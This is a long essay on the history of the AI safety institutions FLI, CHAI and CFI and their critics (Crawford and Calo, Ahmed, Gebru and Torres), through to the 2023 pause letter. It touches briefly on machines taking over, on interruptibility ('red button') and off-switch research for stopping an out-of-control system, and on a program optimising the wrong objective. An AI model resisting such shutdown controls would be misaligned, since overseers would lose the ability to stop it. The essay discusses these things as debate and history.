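Crawford opened her New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, with the warnings by "luminaries like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom" about machines becoming smarter than humans. She wrote that these warnings had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and that the "hand-wringing" distracted people from the sexism and racism that engineers were already building into software.

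FLI fits this description well. Musk had given it $10 million, Bostrom held its largest grant, and it had hosted the Puerto Rico conference. But Musk had also helped start OpenAI in December 2015, and FLI was not the only group holding conferences on the subject. CHAI had not yet opened, and CFI had only been announced.

Crawford's first examples in the New York Times were failures of image recognition. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, Nikon's camera software had misread Asian people as blinking, and Hewlett-Packard's webcams had trouble with dark skin. She blamed the data, because a program that learns from photographs of mostly white people will be worse at recognising everyone else.

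She then turned to COMPAS, but could not explain its uneven errors, since the company kept the formula secret. Publishing it might not have solved the problem, because different rates of reoffending between groups can by themselves cause uneven errors.

The blog Boing Boing reprinted Crawford's conclusion, in which she described the loudest voices on superintelligence as "affluent white men". She wrote that perhaps for them the biggest threat was "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that people who already faced bias had threats to deal with now.

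This criticism is partly right about who made up the three institutions. Of their 38 founders, early staff, advisers and leaders, 32 were men, though the biographies don't record race or wealth. The criticism is weaker as an argument about what to study. It may explain why these men overlooked credit scoring, but it isn't evidence about how likely the predator is, because people who are safe from one risk can still be right about another.

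### Crawford and Calo's alternative

Crawford and Calo (2016) made a fuller argument in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* in October, the month CFI opened. They had helped to organise four workshops on AI for the White House that summer. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, but that there was no agreed method for assessing the effects on people over time.

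Crawford and Calo sorted the existing responses to concerns about AI into three kinds. Companies complied with the law and fixed faults after a scandal, designers asked future users about their values, and commentators discussed thought experiments, especially about machines taking over. Crawford and Calo considered all three valuable but insufficient, even in combination. They objected that thought experiments leave out too much. For example, people who argue over whether a self-driving car should hit five pedestrians or one seldom ask whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

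Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which means studying a system's possible effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. One of their examples was a program that the Chicago police used to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A recent evaluation had found that the police were more likely to target people the program listed, but that crime did not fall. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the history of the police data and to ask people in the neighbourhood about it. They also wanted to know whether the police used similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

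Their other main example was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Suppose a hospital has 100 pneumonia patients with asthma and 100 without. It sends everyone with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment is so good that only five of them get worse. The other patients go to an ordinary ward, where ten get worse. A program trained only on these outcomes will calculate that asthma halves the risk.

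An AI safety researcher would have recognised this problem. The program fitted its data but didn't do what the doctors wanted, much as FLI's robot vacuum cleaner collected dirt without cleaning the floor. She might have started by looking for a better objective for the program, while Crawford and Calo would have started with the hospital's guidelines and the insurance policies that affected which treatment each patient got.

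They mentioned one piece of AI safety research, a "red button" that would let researchers stop a system that was getting out of control. They attributed the idea to Google and listed it, along with Google's correction of its photo labels, among companies' efforts at compliance. The paper they cited was by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. CHAI's researchers published their own paper on off switches the following month. A defendant whom COMPAS rates as high risk has no such button to press. A social-systems analysis would begin with the question of who gets one, which both papers leave aside.

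At the end of the article, Crawford and Calo praised the coming FAT/ML workshop and asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on work like it. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but none of the three institutions. FLI had known Calo for almost two years by then, as he had advised on its research priorities and spoken in Puerto Rico. Three months after the article appeared, he and Crawford were on the same panel at Asilomar.

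### Why the founders wanted separate institutions

CFI's founders gave their reasons for creating the centre in Ó hÉigeartaigh's December 2015 announcement. Russell said that the creation of human-level AI would be "the biggest event in human history". Zoubin Ghahramani, the deputy director, said that machines were already close to human ability at recognising images, translating and driving, and that "we need to understand where this is all leading". Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the most important things the centre could do was let talented people make lasting careers in the field.

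These remarks, together with Tegmark's complaint that government agencies funded almost none of this research, make a reasonable case that researchers should start early if machines might one day match or surpass people and nobody knows when. A new field takes many years to train people and find good methods. Universities mostly hire people who have published in established subjects, so a young philosopher who wanted to spend ten years on controlling superhuman machines would have had few places to apply.

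In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the researchers David Krueger and Naomi Saphra describe how academics used to dismiss AI safety as fringe. The article also points out that people who escape academia's "baggage" by building a separate intellectual world may lose some of academia's strengths too. One of those strengths is having colleagues nearby who disagree with you. CHAI and CFI were university centres, so they gave up less of that contact than FLI did.

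The founders' case answers Crawford's charge of distraction only if the money and attention would not otherwise have gone to present harms. For FLI's money, that seems likely. Musk gave because of the open letter on AI safety, and nothing suggests that he was choosing between AI safety and research on credit scores. The Leverhulme Trust, however, had asked for bold thinking, probably on any subject, so another university could have proposed a centre on discrimination by automated systems and won the same £10 million. The two fields also competed for the time of journalists and students.

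#### How the numbers affect the argument

The argument from high stakes also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Under one of the Asilomar principles, efforts to reduce a risk should be "commensurate" with its expected impact. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that he agreed in general but worried about applying this to tiny probabilities. His example was a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world and had a 0.000001% (one in 100 million) chance of happening.

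Lin feared that large numbers "might break the math". About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so a one-in-100-million chance of a catastrophe that killed them all would mean an expected loss of 75 lives. That loss is serious but unremarkable, and a government might well spend the money on road safety instead. If someone also counts a hundred trillion people who might live in future centuries, the expected loss rises to about a million lives, although no one has learned anything new about the danger.

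But the founders' case did not depend on such a small probability. If the chance of extinction was 1%, the expected loss was 75 million people already alive, which made a strong case for some research even without counting future generations. The disagreement with Crawford is then largely about the probability, which neither she nor the founders could measure. They could have agreed more easily about COMPAS, because ProPublica had counted its errors.

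#### What Lin heard at Asilomar

Crawford and Calo's point that technology can't be separated from society had some support at Asilomar. Lin recalled Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, saying on stage that even perfect AI would leave people with "a social and political problem", because somebody could abuse its power. Sam Harris made a similar remark about God giving us perfect AI today. Lin thought safety required policy and social norms as well as engineering. All three were talking mainly about misuse, but a program can also do harm when used exactly as its maker intended. For example, a lender using a credit-scoring program this way can still turn down women who would have repaid.

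Lin's interview also suggests that the critics and the conference guests were not hostile camps. Crawford and Calo cited a chapter by Lin when they complained about applying the trolley problem to self-driving cars. Three months later, Lin enjoyed catching up with Calo at Asilomar and called him an old friend. He also doubted that there was an "AI community", and compared it to Frankenstein's monster, stitched together from programmers, roboticists and data scientists.

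Lin is a source sympathetic to FLI. Conn worked for FLI, which published the interview, and Lin hoped the contacts he had made would lead to projects and funding. He does not mention Crawford or describe the discussion on her panel. Few other guests have described the private conversations at either conference, and the Chatham House Rule applied in Puerto Rico.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

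In the most detailed study of the people around these institutions, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues asked how people concerned about AI safety had become a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing the research strengthened each other.

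They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and takes a job at a technology company. She reads posts about safety in her spare time. She then notices that the people who guided her career are also influencing journalists and governments.

Some of this fits the three institutions closely. Viktoriya Krakovna did a doctorate at Harvard, helped found FLI and then joined DeepMind, a path much like the imaginary student's. FLI paid for forecasts by Katja Grace and Seth Baum. Even CFI's announcement opened with praise for a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation. But prize competitions do not appear in the early records of any of the three, and CHAI's founding professors already had careers when AI safety was still a small field.

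Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she used to meet the community's members at academic and industry events and found them "a tightly clustered community" outside the mainstream. Some people wore effective altruism merchandise and told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the people. She does not name CHAI, which was on the same campus, and may have been thinking of other groups.

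In the announcement of CFI, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned that AI safety researchers were about to hold a symposium on the future of AI at NIPS, where FAT/ML had held its first workshop a year earlier. This is a small piece of evidence that the safety researchers were not a closed circle, since they were at least presenting their concerns to other computer scientists.

Ahmed and her colleagues began their study because of the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving to effective altruism and research on long-term risk in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the fund's grants had bought professors out of teaching and that the recipients had not looked into the ideas behind the money. Open Philanthropy had a different worry about FLI's 2015 grants, that researchers were describing their usual work as AI safety. Both could happen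 at once if a professor took the money without sharing the funder's ideas and continued the same work.

By design, the study does not examine other communities in depth, which limits its use as evidence about contact with fairness scholars. It can show how AI safety researchers supported each other, but not how often Russell's colleagues talked to Moritz Hardt's.

The article appeared in a special issue with an unusual peer review process. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both connected with Data & Society, told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had objected to authors naming power, sounding negative or generalising about people. The editors therefore asked authors what feedback they had already received, and the authors reviewed each other's papers. The editors suspected that the earlier reviewers were protecting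 their own field, and they may have been right. But authors who share a theme are less likely to catch each other's exaggerations, so the issue's descriptions of what people did deserve more trust than its claims about why they did it.

Someone posted the article's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they drew three comments, none of which disputed the argument. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and could not identify its main point. The poster explained that the paper was someone else's, and the third comment was about formatting.

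### Gebru and Torres on its ancestry

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a stronger claim in the same issue. Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres, a philosopher, told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement they criticise, much of it working on AI safety. Gebru and Torres call that movement TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now.

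DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Gebru and Torres's paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most things people can, became a dominant goal in AI. They trace the values behind this goal to eugenics, the movement that tried to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children.

Torres told Hendrix that profit almost entirely explains why an oil company drills, but is at most half the explanation for AI companies, because the founders of companies such as DeepMind started out believing that superintelligence would bring either utopia or destruction, and investors came later. Torres concluded that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

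The argument is most relevant to FLI. DeepMind's three founders were on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference, and *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal 2025), a summary of the paper, mentions both Tallinn and Musk. Lucas Perry, FLI's project coordinator, listed transhumanism among his interests. At CFI the obvious link is Bostrom, who led the Oxford spoke and had written in favour of human enhancement. CHAI has the weakest link. Most of its funding came from effective altruism, but the biographies of Russell's seven fellow investigators mention none of these movements.

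The origin of an idea does not show what the people who use it now believe. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and fairness scholars use their methods every day to find discrimination. Gebru and Torres could reply that they are criticising a goal, whereas a correlation is only a tool, and that people who plan humanity's distant future have to decide what kinds of people should be in it. That reply is fair about transhumanists, but it has less force against a robotics professor at Berkeley who wants a machine to learn its owner's everyday preferences, such as how she likes her coffee.

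Torres's claim about what would have happened without the ideologies is hard to test. Companies might have pursued general-purpose AI for profit alone once language models began to work well.

Gebru, one of the best-known critics of AI safety, also had a link to CHAI through a colleague, though only after 2017. She had co-founded Black in AI with Rediet Abebe, who became a CHAI affiliate in 2020.

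In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed discussed the influence of AI safety on the press. She said that AGI receives far more funding than work on everyday harms, that philanthropists pay for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential figures in AI came from the safety field. She did not single out FLI, CHAI or CFI in these claims. She wants policymakers to consult experts on the social side of AI "equally, if not first", similar to what Crawford and Calo had asked of funders.

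### The 2023 call for a pause

The dispute became much more public in March 2023, when an FLI letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quoted the letter's warning of an "out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds" and reported experts' objections to some of the campaign's supporters. FLI lists 31,810 signatures.

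FLI cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in its open letter to support a pause in AI development. The paper, by Gebru, Emily Bender and others, is about the biases and environmental impact of large language models. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, researchers FLI had cited criticised the letter harshly, though they too wanted dramatic changes in how companies develop AI. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that AI's harms were already happening and came from the people and companies deploying the systems. They asked regulators to require transparency and accountability and to prevent the exploitation of workers.

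Both sides thought companies were moving too fast, but their remedies would sometimes differ. A six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have helped a woman refused a loan by a lender's much simpler program. A law requiring lenders to explain and justify refusals would help her but would not restrict the largest models. FLI's citation of the paper is also poor evidence of engagement, because FLI could have read it without speaking to its authors.

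Within days, FLI published its own answers in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It accepted that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent" and argued that full agreement on all the difficult issues was impossible. It also admitted that some early names were false. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and people had maliciously added other people's names.

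People connected with CFI were divided over the letter. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed it and explained why on BBC radio, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Eleanor Drage, who studies gender and AI at CFI, remarked on her podcast The Good Robot that "all the big tech bros like Elon Musk" had got involved, a phrase similar to the language of Crawford's essay seven years earlier. By 2023, a person at CFI could hear both sides from colleagues, which would have been much harder in 2016.

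Six months after FLI's letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working on more powerful models. He said executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". He may well be remembering his expectations correctly, but the letter had asked for an immediate pause, and people whose plans fail often remember having had lower hopes than they did.

### Later joint statements

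FLI made its clearest move towards present harms in October 2023, when it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, asking for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. Sneha Revanur had started Encode Justice in 2020 to campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, which was almost exactly the problem that ProPublica investigated in Broward County. The letter is good evidence that FLI could work with people from that side of the debate, but Encode Justice did not exist when FLI was choosing its first grantees and guests.

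Two years later FLI returned to long-term risk with a statement calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. The breadth of the coalition is weak evidence of contact between researchers, because signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to working with the other signatories. FLI had published a poll a few days earlier in which three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, with oversight like that for medicines.

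A month before the statement, AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, argued that nobody should treat superintelligence as an inevitable future of AI. It was criticising people who worry about long-term risk, but FLI has to agree on this point, because asking governments to prevent something inevitable would make no sense.
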